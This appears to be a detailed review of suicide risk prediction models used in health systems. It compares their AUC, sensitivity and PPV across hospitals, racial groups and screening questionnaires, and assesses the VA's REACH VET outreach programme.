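The AUC and sensitivity barely vary between the hospitals, although their patients differ widely. The share of African American patients, for example, ranged from 6% at Partners to 31% at Boston Medical Center. A flag multiplied the odds by 3.3 to 3.9 at every hospital, so the sixfold range in PPV comes almost entirely from the base rates.

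The method is fairly weak, though. The 2018 model had an LR+ of about 6 when it flagged the top 10% of visits. The PPVs also cover years, because a patient counted as flagged if the score had passed the threshold at any point in the record, and the first flag came an average of 2.1 years before the attempt. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that the models looked weaker because their data missed care at other hospitals.

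The researchers conclude that health systems may do better to share a method for building models than a finished model. In their results, the method worked about equally well at each hospital that refitted it. The study doesn't show how well the Boston weights would have worked in Houston, because nobody tested them there.

### Live scores at Vanderbilt

The Vanderbilt team's 2017 random forest had an AUC of 0.90 for predicting attempts within 30 days in its easier test, which compared patients who attempted suicide with randomly chosen hospital patients. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) then ran it in the hospital's live record system, as reported in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*.

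From June 2019 to April 2020, the system calculated a score whenever an adult registered for an emergency visit, a hospital stay or day surgery. It made 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients, about 392 a day. Clinicians did not see the scores, so a high score could not prompt care that prevented an attempt. The researchers read patients' records and confirmed 129 attempts by 85 people within 30 days of discharge. They also tested whether the scores predicted suicidal ideation, meaning a visit at which a clinician recorded suicidal thoughts.

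| Setting | AUC, suicide attempt | AUC, suicidal ideation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole medical centre | 0.797 | 0.836 |
| Adult hospital | 0.842 | 0.770 |
| Emergency department | 0.700 | 0.777 |
| Psychiatric services | 0.544 | 0.634 |

The model performed close to chance among psychiatric patients. Walsh and colleagues give three likely reasons: most of these patients have the risk factors that distinguish higher-risk patients in other settings, few attempts occurred, and psychiatric treatment lowers the risk. For suicidal ideation, the AUC is higher for the whole centre than for any of the three settings, so part of the model's apparent performance must come from ranking psychiatric patients above, for example, surgical ones, which any clinician could do.

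In the group with the highest scores, one prediction in 271 was followed by an attempt, a PPV of 0.37%. That is about three times the average of 0.11%. For suicidal ideation, the figure was one in 23. Walsh and colleagues call this the number needed to screen, which is 1 divided by the PPV, and they describe 271 as feasible. They compare it with the 418 people whom doctors had to screen for abnormal blood fats to prevent one cardiac death. This comparison is too favorable to the model, because 418 is the number screened per death prevented, while 271 is the number screened per attempt predicted. If follow-up prevented one in five of those attempts, the comparable number would be 1,355.

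The results also depended on whether staff in that part of the hospital already asked every patient about suicide. The top tenth of scores included 29 of 58 attempts where they did not, but only 7 of 45 where they did, fewer than in the group just below. The counts are small, but they are not evidence that the model could identify the patients at highest risk where everyone was screened.

Calibration was poor, as the researchers had expected. About 20% of the people in the training sample had attempted suicide, compared with about 0.1% of the live visits, so the scores were far too high. The published correction for the whole centre has an intercept a of −5.49 and a slope b of 0.19. By the log-odds formula, a score of 10% meant a real risk of about 0.27% and a score of 1% meant about 0.17%, so a tenfold difference in score corresponded to a 1.6-fold difference in risk. The researchers fitted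 a correction on the first five months of data, and the corrected scores passed a standard calibration test in the next five. This kind of correction cannot improve the AUC of 0.544 in psychiatric services, because it doesn't change how the scores rank patients.

### Published weights in new places

The 2018 model performed about as well in a similar health system. In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020) tested it at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which was not among the original seven systems but, like them, both insures and treats its members. The AUC was 0.82, the sensitivity 41.3% and the PPV 6.4%, compared with 0.851, 43.7% and 5.4% in the original study.

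Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*. They worked with the White Mountain Apache Tribe, which approved the study, and used records from a unit of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to American Indian and Alaska Native people. They applied two published models, the 2018 primary care model and the Vanderbilt forest, without retraining them, to about 332,000 visits by 13,761 adults between 2017 and 2021. In the sample used to test the 2018 model, American Indian patients made only 1.1% of the visits. Private insurance covered 84% of all visits in that sample, compared with 11% of the patients in the tribal study.

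The researchers expected both models to do worse than before. The Vanderbilt forest did, with an AUC of 0.68 for attempts within 90 days, while the 2018 model reached 0.81. The 10% of visits that the 2018 model scored highest included 51% of the visits followed by an attempt, compared with 20% for the forest. With thresholds set so that each model caught about 37% of the visits followed by an attempt, the PPV was 2.0% for the 2018 model and 0.6% for the forest.

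Haroz and colleagues then shuffled the values of each predictor in turn and measured how far the AUC fell, which shows how much a model depends on that predictor. Body mass index ranked third in importance in the Vanderbilt forest but 810th here. Neighbourhood deprivation fell from 5th to 46th, perhaps because people in one small area have similar scores. The forest also relied heavily on counts of billing codes, which vary with each hospital's habits. The 2018 model used fewer predictors, chosen by experts for their known links to suicide. It kept its accuracy even though the unit had no answers to individual PHQ-9 questions.

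Both models were badly calibrated at first. The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the rate observed among patients with similar scores and never reverses the order of two patients. Both models then passed the calibration test, but the forest still ranked patients poorly.

Retraining adds little when a model already ranks patients well. The same research group later built a model from the unit's own records, and its AUC was 0.83 (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*).

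The 2018 model failed at UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model's predictors for 755,322 outpatient visits between October 2017 and January 2025. They applied the published weights unchanged and also fitted new weights to their own data.

| Test site | Published model | AUC, unchanged | AUC, logistic regression fitted on local data |
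|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Health Service, all visits | 2018 model for primary care | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Indian Health Service, all visits | Vanderbilt forest | 0.68 | not tested |
| UMass Memorial, primary care | 2018 model for primary care | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| UMass Memorial, mental health | 2018 model for mental health | 0.65 | 0.82–0.89 |

(The UMass figures in the last column are for models with the same predictors as the 2018 ones. The range depends on whether the researchers gave extra weight to the rare attempts in training.)

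Two details suggest the data were at least part of the cause. An attempt followed only 0.16% of mental health visits at UMass, about a quarter of the 0.62% in the 2018 study. UMass patients may be at lower risk, but the UMass study used the hospital group's own records, which would miss many attempts treated at other hospitals. The predicted risks at UMass were also oddly high. About 1% of primary care visits had a predicted risk above 50%, but an attempt followed only about 3% of those visits. In the 2018 study, even the top 0.5% of mental health visits had an average predicted risk of 13%. Some predictors probably meant different things in the two sets of records.

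The model has therefore done well in fairly closed systems, where one organisation provides most of a patient's care, and badly in an open one. This pattern comes from three sites, so it may not hold.

### Traditional algorithms and deep learning at UMass

Josselyn and colleagues also compared traditional algorithms with deep learning, training both on UMass data. On mental health visits, XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, had an AUC of 0.98, a sensitivity of 70% and a PPV of 99%. It correctly flagged about 174 of the 249 test visits that came before an attempt and wrongly flagged about two in more than 150,000 visits. No other cohort study of outpatients has results close to these.

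The most likely explanation is that the researchers, like those of the 2018 study, randomly split visits rather than patients, so the same person could be in both the training and the test data. A flexible algorithm can then recognise that person from a distinctive combination of age, diagnoses and prescriptions, without learning anything that applies to new patients. The 2018 model, a weighted sum of 94 predictors, was much less able to memorise individuals. When Josselyn and colleagues trained XGBoost on primary care visits and tested it on mental health visits, the AUC fell to 0.81 and the sensitivity to 2%. They attributed the drop to differences between the two kinds of clinic, which may explain some of it, but memorising patients would also produce this result. The gain from local retraining is therefore probably smaller than it looks. The poor result for the unchanged 2018 weights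 does not depend on how the researchers split the data.

The neural networks did not rank patients better than XGBoost. In primary care, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.80, and the networks had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.75. Josselyn and colleagues credit deep learning with higher sensitivity, since one version of TabNet, a network designed for tables of data, flagged 44% of the primary care visits before an attempt, compared with 22% for XGBoost. But they used the same threshold for every model, flagging any visit with a score above 50%. TabNet gave many more visits such a score, and its PPV was 1%, compared with 47% for XGBoost. Lowering XGBoost's threshold would have raised its sensitivity too.

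XGBoost trained on mental health visits ranked primary care visits by risk almost as well as XGBoost trained on primary care visits (0.79 against 0.80). But at the fixed 50% threshold it flagged none of the visits that came before an attempt, so it could not be used as it stood.

### Later years and the move to telehealth

Simon and colleagues found that the 2018 model for attempts remained accurate on visits as late as 2019, but their data stop just before the COVID-19 pandemic moved much outpatient care to phone and video. The change could affect several predictors. Patients who would have filled in a PHQ-9 in the waiting room may leave it blank, and people who avoid emergency departments have fewer emergency visits on record, regardless of their mental health.

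There is little direct evidence on whether the pandemic made these models less accurate. The tribal study ran until late 2021, and the AUC of the 2018 model rose with each year of visits, so the pandemic did not obviously harm it there, but Haroz and colleagues did not set out to compare remote visits with visits in person. The Vanderbilt test ended in April 2020. The UMass data run to January 2025, but the researchers pooled all the years and left testing over time to future work. A health system using a model trained before 2020 would have to check it on its own recent visits.

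### Accuracy by race and ethnicity

An average AUC can hide a group for whom the model barely works. In 2021 a team led by Yates Coley tested this for suicide deaths within 90 days of a mental health visit, using nearly 14 million visits by 1.4 million people in seven health systems. They trained a logistic regression with LASSO and a random forest on half of the patients and tested them on the other half, so nobody was in both. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) gives the AUC for each group:

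| Patients | Visits followed by a suicide, both halves | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 313 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

The differences in sensitivity were larger. When the regression flagged the 10% of all visits with the highest predicted risk, it caught 62% of the visits before a suicide among White patients, 28% among patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, and 10% among Black patients.

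The model ranked risk poorly for American Indian patients and those with no recorded race. Its ranking was only moderately worse for Black patients, and much of the problem for them seems to come from using the same threshold for every group. If scores followed bell curves, a model with an AUC of 0.775 would identify about 40% of the visits before a suicide by flagging a tenth of Black patients' visits. The actual model identified 10%, which suggests that far fewer than a tenth of Black patients' visits scored above the threshold. Suicides were recorded after 0.56 in 10,000 visits by Black patients and 2.65 in 10,000 by White patients, so a model trained on these records would give Black patients lower scores.

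The researchers offered several explanations, which would call for different remedies:

- Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients face barriers to mental health care, so their records contain less information about risk.
- Clinicians are less likely to diagnose and treat mental illness in these groups even when they do get care, so a missing diagnosis says less about them.
- Officials may record some of their suicides as accidents. The model then learns from wrong outcomes, and the test also marks it against wrong outcomes.
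- The groups are small, and the training process favours whatever works for the largest group, which is White patients.

Small numbers clearly affect the result for American Indian patients, since only 21 of their visits came before a suicide and roughly half of those would have been in the test data. Small numbers can't explain the result for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, who had more such visits than Asian patients but a far lower AUC. These patients also had the highest suicide rate of any group, at 5.7 per 10,000 visits. Walter Wilson Jr., who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's council on minority mental health, asked in Psychiatric News whether these patients distrust health care or have too few appointments for anyone to record the information. In either case, the model would have little data about them.

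Models that predict attempts may not have the same problem. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that Kaiser Permanente's clinics use models that predict attempts, not the death models in the study. An audit of the Washington model found no racial or ethnic disparities in accuracy. Healio (2023), a medical news site, reported a similar finding from Santiago Papini and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Both results come from organisations that use such models, but they are plausible because attempts are much more common than deaths, which gives the models more cases to learn from in every group.

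The tribal study also shows that the AUC is not always low for American Indian patients. The 2018 primary care model for deaths had an AUC of 0.86 in that study, though the data included only 37 deaths, and the model for attempts had an AUC of 0.81. The data on deaths came from the tribe's own suicide surveillance, so misclassified suicides were probably less of a problem.

Many hospitals would have too few cases to run such an audit on their own data. At UMass, one Black patient in the primary care test data and twelve in the mental health test data attempted suicide after a visit. Josselyn and colleagues found much lower sensitivity for Black patients than for White patients, but with so few cases, one or two people could change the result.

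## Comparison with clinicians, questionnaires and phone surveys

Clinics without a prediction model rely on clinicians' judgement or questionnaires to decide which patients need follow-up. These methods also have low PPVs, because they try to predict the same rare event. In studies that compared them with models on the same patients, models usually ranked patients by risk more accurately, but most of the models' flags were still wrong.

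### Clinicians' judgement

Randall and colleagues (2019) found that clinicians' assessments of patients who had harmed themselves had an AUC of 0.54 over 12 months, barely better than chance. Fazel, Runeson and colleagues, in *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools*, call it the only study they know of that tested clinical judgement after self-harm. Their 11-item calculator, OxSATS, had an AUC of 0.77 when they tested it in a new region. The two figures come from different patients, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

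Kate Bentley and colleagues (2025) had far more data, from 12 hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Nonacs (2025) summarises the results in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk*. Between 2019 and 2023, 2,577 clinicians assessed 89,957 patients with a structured interview and rated each patient's overall risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers then looked for emergency department visits with a suicide attempt code in the next 90 days. They also trained models on the 87 items the clinicians had filled in during the assessment.

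| Setting | Attempt within 90 days | AUC, clinician's rating | AUC, model using the clinician's 87 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinics | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Hospital wards | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency departments | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The model used only information that the clinicians had recorded themselves, so they evidently collect useful information but combine it less well than a regression or a decision tree does. Part of the gap arises because the clinicians' rating has only four levels. Many pairs of patients therefore get the same rating, and the AUC counts a tie as half a correct ranking.

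Nonacs does not report PPVs, but the AUCs allow a rough estimate. If scores followed bell curves and the threshold left 95% of patients who did not attempt suicide unflagged, the model's PPV would be about 1% in outpatient clinics and 11% in emergency departments, even though its AUC is lowest there.

All of these studies probably understate clinicians' accuracy, because clinicians usually act when they rate a patient as high risk, and if they prevent an attempt, their correct rating is counted as a false alarm. Researchers can keep a model's scores from influencing care by hiding them from staff, as the Vanderbilt team did, but clinicians always know their own ratings.

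Routine ratings may not be real forecasts either. Barwon Health, an Australian health service, required staff to complete a suicide risk checklist at intake, every 91 days and at discharge. *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* reports that the checklist's main purpose was to document, for legal reasons, that somebody had considered the risk. The paper found that a model built on the records predicted better than the checklist, but the checklist is a weak comparison.

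### Clinicians, records and patients' own answers in one emergency department

In their 2022 study, Nock and colleagues enrolled adults who came to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital with psychiatric problems between 2015 and 2017, and 1,818 of them completed the first survey. Before discharge, the clinician estimated the chance, in steps of 10 percentage points, that the patient would attempt suicide if untreated. The patient answered 67 to 97 questions on a tablet and did two short reaction-time tests, which took 25 minutes on average. The study also used a naive Bayes score from the patient's health record, like the one Barak-Corren and colleagues built.

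| Source of the prediction | AUC, 1 month | AUC, 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health record | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Health record and clinician | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and health record | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Each AUC has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.05, so the health record's advantage over the clinicians could easily be due to chance. The advantage of the patients' answers is more certain, especially over six months. Clinicians' assessments added little once the model had those answers. A questionnaire with only the 20 most useful items, combined with the record score, did about as well as the full one. Nock and colleagues suggest that patients disclose some things, such as childhood maltreatment, more readily to a computer than to a person.

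The combined model was most useful for ruling patients out. Only 6.4% of the attempts in the following month came from the half of patients with the lowest scores.

In this study, 12.9% of patients attempted suicide within a month, compared with 2.4% within 90 days in Bentley's emergency departments, which belong to the same hospital group. Nock and colleagues counted attempts that patients reported in follow-up surveys as well as those in the records, while Bentley's team counted only attempts coded in emergency visits. The patients also differed, and about 40% of Nock's did not complete the one-month survey, though the researchers used weighting to correct for this. Still, a gap this wide suggests that hospital codes miss many attempts, even among patients the hospital has just assessed for suicide risk.

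### One question about thoughts of death

Item 9 of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, is a much simpler test. Simon, Rutter and colleagues (2013), in *Does Response on the PHQ-9 Depression Questionnaire Predict Subsequent Suicide Attempt or Suicide Death?*, followed 84,418 outpatients who had filled in the form. Of those who answered "nearly every day", 4% attempted suicide within a year, compared with 0.4% of those who answered "not at all".

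The tenfold difference in risk between answers to item 9 is impressive for one question. The top 5% of mental health visits in the 2018 model had a higher risk (5.4%) than patients with the highest item 9 score, even though the follow-up period was only a quarter as long. A clinic that uses item 9 alone also learns nothing about patients who left it blank, as most did in the 2018 study.

### Screening every child in an emergency department

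Hospitals more often use questionnaires designed for suicide risk. The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) has four questions about wishing to be dead, feeling that one would be better off dead, recent thoughts of suicide, and past attempts. A "yes" to any of them leads to a fifth question about current thoughts. The Columbia scale covers suicidal thoughts and behaviour in more detail and sorts people into low, moderate and high risk.

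After Parkland Health in Dallas began screening every patient for suicide risk in 2015, the share of encounters with an identified risk rose from 0.7% to 3.5%, according to Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026). In outpatient clinics it rose from 0.04% to 1.6%. These figures cover 5.2 million encounters, but they count positive screens rather than later attempts, so they cannot show how many of the extra flags were correct.

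*Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire screening with a predictive model on 19,653 patients aged 10 to 18 who came to the emergency department of a children's hospital in the north-eastern United States between September 2019 and August 2021. Staff gave patients the ASQ, followed by a short version of the Columbia scale if the result was positive but not acute. The model was a LASSO regression on age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis codes and past attempts. The researchers left out race because they were concerned about bias.

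Of these patients, 495 (2.5%) were treated for a suicide attempt during a follow-up of six months to two and a half years. Screening classified 8.1% of patients as being at moderate or high risk, so for a fair comparison the researchers set the model's threshold to flag the same percentage.

| | Screening | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity | 37% | 51% |
| PPV | 11% | 16% |

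The two methods often flagged different children. Of the 495 who later attempted suicide, both methods flagged 126, only screening flagged 55, and only the model flagged 125. Together they found 62%, but using both produces more flags than using either one alone.

The model's advantage seems to come from the patient's history. Aseltine and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison in children in which the model used only the diagnoses from a single emergency visit, and the ASQ did slightly better. In the 2025 study, children whom the model flagged had a median of 11 recorded diagnoses, against 8 for those who screened positive. A questionnaire should do better for a child the hospital has never seen before.

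The comparison is biased against screening, because staff saw the screening results, but not the model's flags, and arranged further assessment and help for the children at moderate or high risk. The model correctly flagged about 70 more patients than screening did. To account for that gap, the extra care would have to have prevented more than 70 attempts, or more than 28% of those that would otherwise have followed a positive screen, because the model had flagged many of the same children and would also have gained some correct flags. Few interventions work that well, so the model probably did rank these children better.

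### The American Indian emergency department study

Goklish and colleagues asked how a hospital that already screens everyone should use a model. They studied adult visits from October 2019 to October 2021 at an Indian Health Service emergency department that introduced the ASQ for all patients. Staff recorded an ASQ result at 26,896 of 42,915 visits. These visits came from 7,897 patients, 98% of them American Indian. A suicide attempt or death followed 102 visits (0.4%) within 90 days, and these came from 55 people.

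The model was the logistic regression that the same group had built from this facility's records. The researchers tested it at two thresholds, the top 5% and the top 25% of scores, on patients who were not in its training data. They then combined it with the ASQ, flagging a visit either if at least one method was positive or only if both were. The numbers of flagged visits below are calculated from the published rates, except for the 824 positive screens, which the researchers counted.

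| Rule for flagging a visit | Visits flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ASQ | 824 | 18% | 2.2% |
| Model, top 5% | about 1,250 | 43% | 3.5% |
| Model, top 25% | about 6,750 | 78% | 1.2% |
| Positive ASQ or model's top 5% | about 1,820 | 48% | 2.7% |
| Positive ASQ or model's top 25% | about 7,000 | 80% | 1.2% |
| Positive ASQ and model's top 5% | about 250 | 13% | 5.0% |
| Positive ASQ and model's top 25% | about 550 | 16% | 2.9% |

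Screening found about 18 of the 102 visits. The model's top 5% included about 44, with a higher PPV even though the model flagged 50% more visits. A positive ASQ multiplied the odds by about 6 and a flag from the model by about 9.5 (their likelihood ratios).

Requiring both raised the PPV to 5.0%, the highest in the table, but left only about 13 correct flags, so the uncertainty interval is wide, from 1.4% to 8.6%. This rule also missed almost nine in ten of the visits that came before an attempt or death.

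Counting either a positive ASQ or a model score in the top 5% as a flag caught about 49 visits. If a hospital already uses the ASQ, adding the model's top 5% brings about 31 more correct flags and about 960 more false alarms. Roughly 3% of the added flags are correct, which is better than the 2.2% for the ASQ itself. If a hospital already uses the model, adding the ASQ brings about five more correct flags and more than 550 more false alarms. Only about 1% of those added flags are correct, so a patient who screened positive but scored below the model's top 5% was at about twice the average risk.

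The ASQ may still be useful, because patients with a positive result received a further assessment from behavioural health staff, which may have prevented some attempts. Goklish and colleagues point out that part of the model's accuracy comes from past screening, since its predictors included earlier screening results and recorded suicidal thoughts.

The low sensitivity is still worrying. Of the 55 people who attempted or died by suicide, 41 had not screened positive at any visit in the previous 90 days, including everyone who died. No one had validated the ASQ in American Indian or Alaska Native populations. Patients may not trust the health system enough to answer honestly, and staff sometimes gave the questions on paper and sometimes aloud. The researchers did not record how each screening was done, so they could not tell how much of the low sensitivity came from the questionnaire and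 how much from the way staff gave it.

Goklish and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep screening everyone and use the model as a backup. Requiring both a high score and a positive screen could save staff time if nurses screened only high-scoring patients, but then nobody would ask a low-scoring patient who wanted to disclose suicidal thoughts. A high score can instead prompt staff to reassess a patient who screened negative, or to check one whom nobody screened, which was the case at 37% of the visits. The ASQ covers patients whose records are too short for the model to use.

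An earlier study of another population, which Goklish and colleagues cite, gives good evidence that questionnaires and health records complement each other. A Vanderbilt team combined the Columbia scale with its live model on 120,398 adult encounters. The combination predicted both suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts better than either method alone, over several time periods. This makes sense because a questionnaire captures how a patient feels today, while the record covers several years of history.

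### The older rating scales

Long before machine learning, psychiatrists added up risk factors on paper scales and classed patients above a cut-off as high risk. Carter and colleagues (2017) pooled results from such scales and found a PPV of 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm. According to *Doctors, suicide and mental illness*, they concluded that no high-risk instrument was clinically useful.

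Spittal and colleagues pooled results from cohort studies of machine learning and found PPVs of 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. In a press release on Scimex (2025), a science news service, they called the algorithms "no better than traditional risk assessment scales". Judged by these PPVs alone, that is fair, and the older scales even look better for self-harm.

The patients were not alike, though. Many of the people in Carter's review were in hospital after self-harm, and for this group the scales had a PPV of 32.5%. Spittal and colleagues put the share who return to hospital after further self-harm within a year at 16%. By the odds formula, a scale that raises 16% to 32.5% has an LR+ of about 2.5. The machine-learning models had a pooled LR+ of 9.4 in patients whose base rate was 2.1%. So the scales had a higher PPV because they started with patients at higher risk, and a flag from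 a scale added much less information. (The follow-up periods in Carter's studies varied, so the 2.5 is approximate.)

That does not prove that a model would beat the scales on the same patients. Models also lose much of their predictive power in high-risk groups, as the Vanderbilt model did among psychiatric patients. In Nock's emergency department study, the best model had an LR+ of about 2.8 when it flagged the top quarter of patients, close to the figure for the paper scales.

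No large study has tested machine learning models and short questionnaires on the same high-risk patients. The closest substitute is a dispute over OxSATS, which was built with conventional statistics. Cockburn and Large consider its AUC similar to that of the Manchester Self-Harm Rule, which has only four items. Fazel and colleagues reply that the difference is large, and that the AUC is a poor way to compare tools because it ignores calibration. The AUC does ignore calibration, but a well-calibrated tool that ranks patients no better than four questions would still pick out much the same people.

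For ordinary patients the evidence favours the models more clearly. Aseltine's and Goklish's comparisons tested models and modern screening questionnaires on the same patients, and the models' PPVs were about one and a half times as high. This contradicts the claim that the models are no better, although a PPV of 16% or 3.5% is still low.

### Phone surveys a week ahead

Records change only when a patient sees a clinician, and questionnaires capture one moment, but suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within hours. For this reason, Matthew Nock, the Harvard psychologist who led the emergency department study, has spent years surveying people through their phones. His team's latest study appeared in the *Journal of Psychopathology and Clinical Science* in 2026. The team predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened, according to *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts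 a week in advance* (2026), an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

The participants were more than 600 people who had just left treatment. Some were adults who had received psychiatric care in an emergency department, and the others were aged 12 to 19 and had been inpatients because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. An app offered them six surveys a day for three months and one a day for the next three. Each survey had 20 questions, answered on a slider from 0 to 10. Three covered suicidal thinking (the urge, the intent and the ability to resist), and 17 covered moods such as feeling trapped, hopeless, agitated or energetic. The researchers also used how long people took to open each survey and to finish it.

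Nearly 500 people completed at least one full survey. Together they completed more than 77,000, an average of about 150 each, or roughly a quarter of the surveys the app offered.

Agitation predicted suicide attempts much more strongly than depression did. Each extra point on the agitation slider was associated with an 11% higher likelihood of an attempt. If that effect compounds, a person at 10 would be almost three times as likely to attempt suicide as a person at 0.

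The 75% is the model's sensitivity. Harvard FAS gives neither a PPV nor a false-alarm rate, and readers need one of them to judge how good that is. In Nock's 2022 study, 22% of patients attempted suicide within six months, or a little under 1% per week. The table uses an assumed weekly rate of 1% for recently treated people and 0.05% for ordinary mental health outpatients. The outpatient figure is the 90-day rate in the 2018 study divided evenly over the period. The sensitivity is 75% throughout, and the specificities are invented.

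| Specificity | PPV for one week, recently treated people | PPV for one week, ordinary outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 13% | 0.7% |

Even at a specificity of 90%, a participant who never attempted suicide would be flagged in two or three of the 26 weeks. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a text message or a phone call. A health system that offered the same surveys to all its outpatients would get nearly 20 times as many false alarms for each correct flag.

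The high-risk sample also changes the task. A model built on health records mostly has to find the few patients in danger among many who are not. All of Nock's participants had recently been in crisis, so his model has to predict when the danger is greatest. *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking*, by Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues, describes the weeks after a psychiatric hospital stay as the period of highest risk for attempts, so a model could get part of its accuracy from the time since discharge alone. It would be useful to know how much the daily answers add to that.

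*Predicting Imminent Suicidal Thoughts and Nonfatal Attempts* followed up 1,021 high-risk people after 3, 14 and 28 days, and the short follow-up alone did not improve the prediction of attempts. If Nock's result holds up, it is probably because he measured people's states far more often.

The team also predicted 87% of "suicide-related events", which include hospital admissions to prevent an attempt. This figure is harder to interpret because the study had a system that alerted staff when someone reported a strong intent to die. If an alert led to an admission, the person's answer helped to cause the event it was used to predict.

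## What happened when health systems acted on the flags

A correct flag helps a patient only if somebody sees it, contacts the patient and offers care that lowers the risk. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the largest programme built on such flags. Non-randomised evaluations of the programme found fewer recorded suicide attempts but no fewer deaths. Randomised trials elsewhere have tested single steps in this process. In one, an alert that interrupted the clinician led to many more assessments. In another, outreach to people with suicidal thoughts did not reduce self-harm.

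### How the veterans' programme works

VA launched REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) nationally in early 2017. Each month a model scores everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years, and each medical facility gets a list of its own patients in the top 0.1%. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, covered seven facilities, whose lists in June 2021 had between 16 and 46 names. Nationally the model flagged about 6,800 patients a month that year, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.

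The first version of the model was a penalised regression, like the 2018 outpatient model. VA's researchers had started with 381 variables and found that 61 of them predicted about as well. The 61 include past suicide attempts, psychiatric diagnoses, certain prescriptions and recent emergency visits.

A coordinator at each facility reads the list, chooses a clinician for each case, and notifies that clinician within a week. The clinician has another week to check the record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments, and to contact the veteran. The VA instructs clinicians to tell veterans that their statistical risk is raised and to discuss further care, but it does not specify which care to offer.

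When a veteran is flagged, a clinician, usually one they already know, talks with them. In Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), Matthew Miller, VA's head of suicide prevention, describes an unscripted conversation in which the clinician explains that the veteran appears to be at elevated risk, offers help and asks what the veteran thinks would be useful.

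Clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged veterans in March 2017, 86% by December 2018 and 99% in September 2021, when 89% of the attempts succeeded (McCarthy gives the full series in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*). Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep pursuing veterans who did not respond.

It is less clear whether clinicians learn anything new from the flags. GAO compared the lists with VA's older system, in which staff label patients as high risk by hand. Of the 98,814 veterans whom the model flagged between February 2017 and June 2021, 76% did not have that label beforehand. But officials at all seven facilities told the auditors that most of the flagged veterans were already in care and known to them. VA's unpublished evaluations suggested that the model may mostly flag people who already get the most intensive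 mental health care.

The model also keeps flagging the same people, because a score based on two years of records changes slowly. Veterans who had been on a list more than once accounted for 72% of all flags, and more than 1,400 veterans were on over 20 lists. Clinicians do not have to repeat the outreach each time. But one official said the model had also identified newly diagnosed cancer patients who had no contact with mental health staff, flagging them because they were often in hospital.

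### Fewer recorded attempts

Regression to the mean complicates any evaluation of a programme like this. Veterans enter the top 0.1% at a bad moment, often soon after an attempt or a hospital stay, and many would improve without a phone call. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the programme with that improvement.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, dealt with this by running the model on old records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. That gave them 36,604 veterans whom it would have flagged, to set against the 40,816 whom it did flag from March 2017 to December 2018. In both periods they also followed the next tier down, the veterans between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%, who got no outreach. For each group they measured how the share of people with a recorded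 suicide attempt changed between the six months before the flag date and the six months after it:

| Period | Top 0.1% | Next tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

A before-and-after study would have reported the full drop of 10 percentage points, but a drop of 7 points also occurred before the programme, when nobody was calling veterans. Subtracting the change in the next tier, to remove the effect of whatever else was happening at VA, leaves a drop of 4 points before the programme and 6 points during it. The estimated effect is the difference of 2 points, or one fewer veteran with a recorded attempt for every 50 flagged.

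The published headline figure, adjusted for age and sex, is larger, at 5 points (uncertainty interval 3 to 6). It is odd that the adjustment matters so much, because a person's age and sex hardly change within a year and should barely affect a comparison of changes. The larger figure may come from the form of the statistical model, and the 2-point figure is easier to trace to the data.

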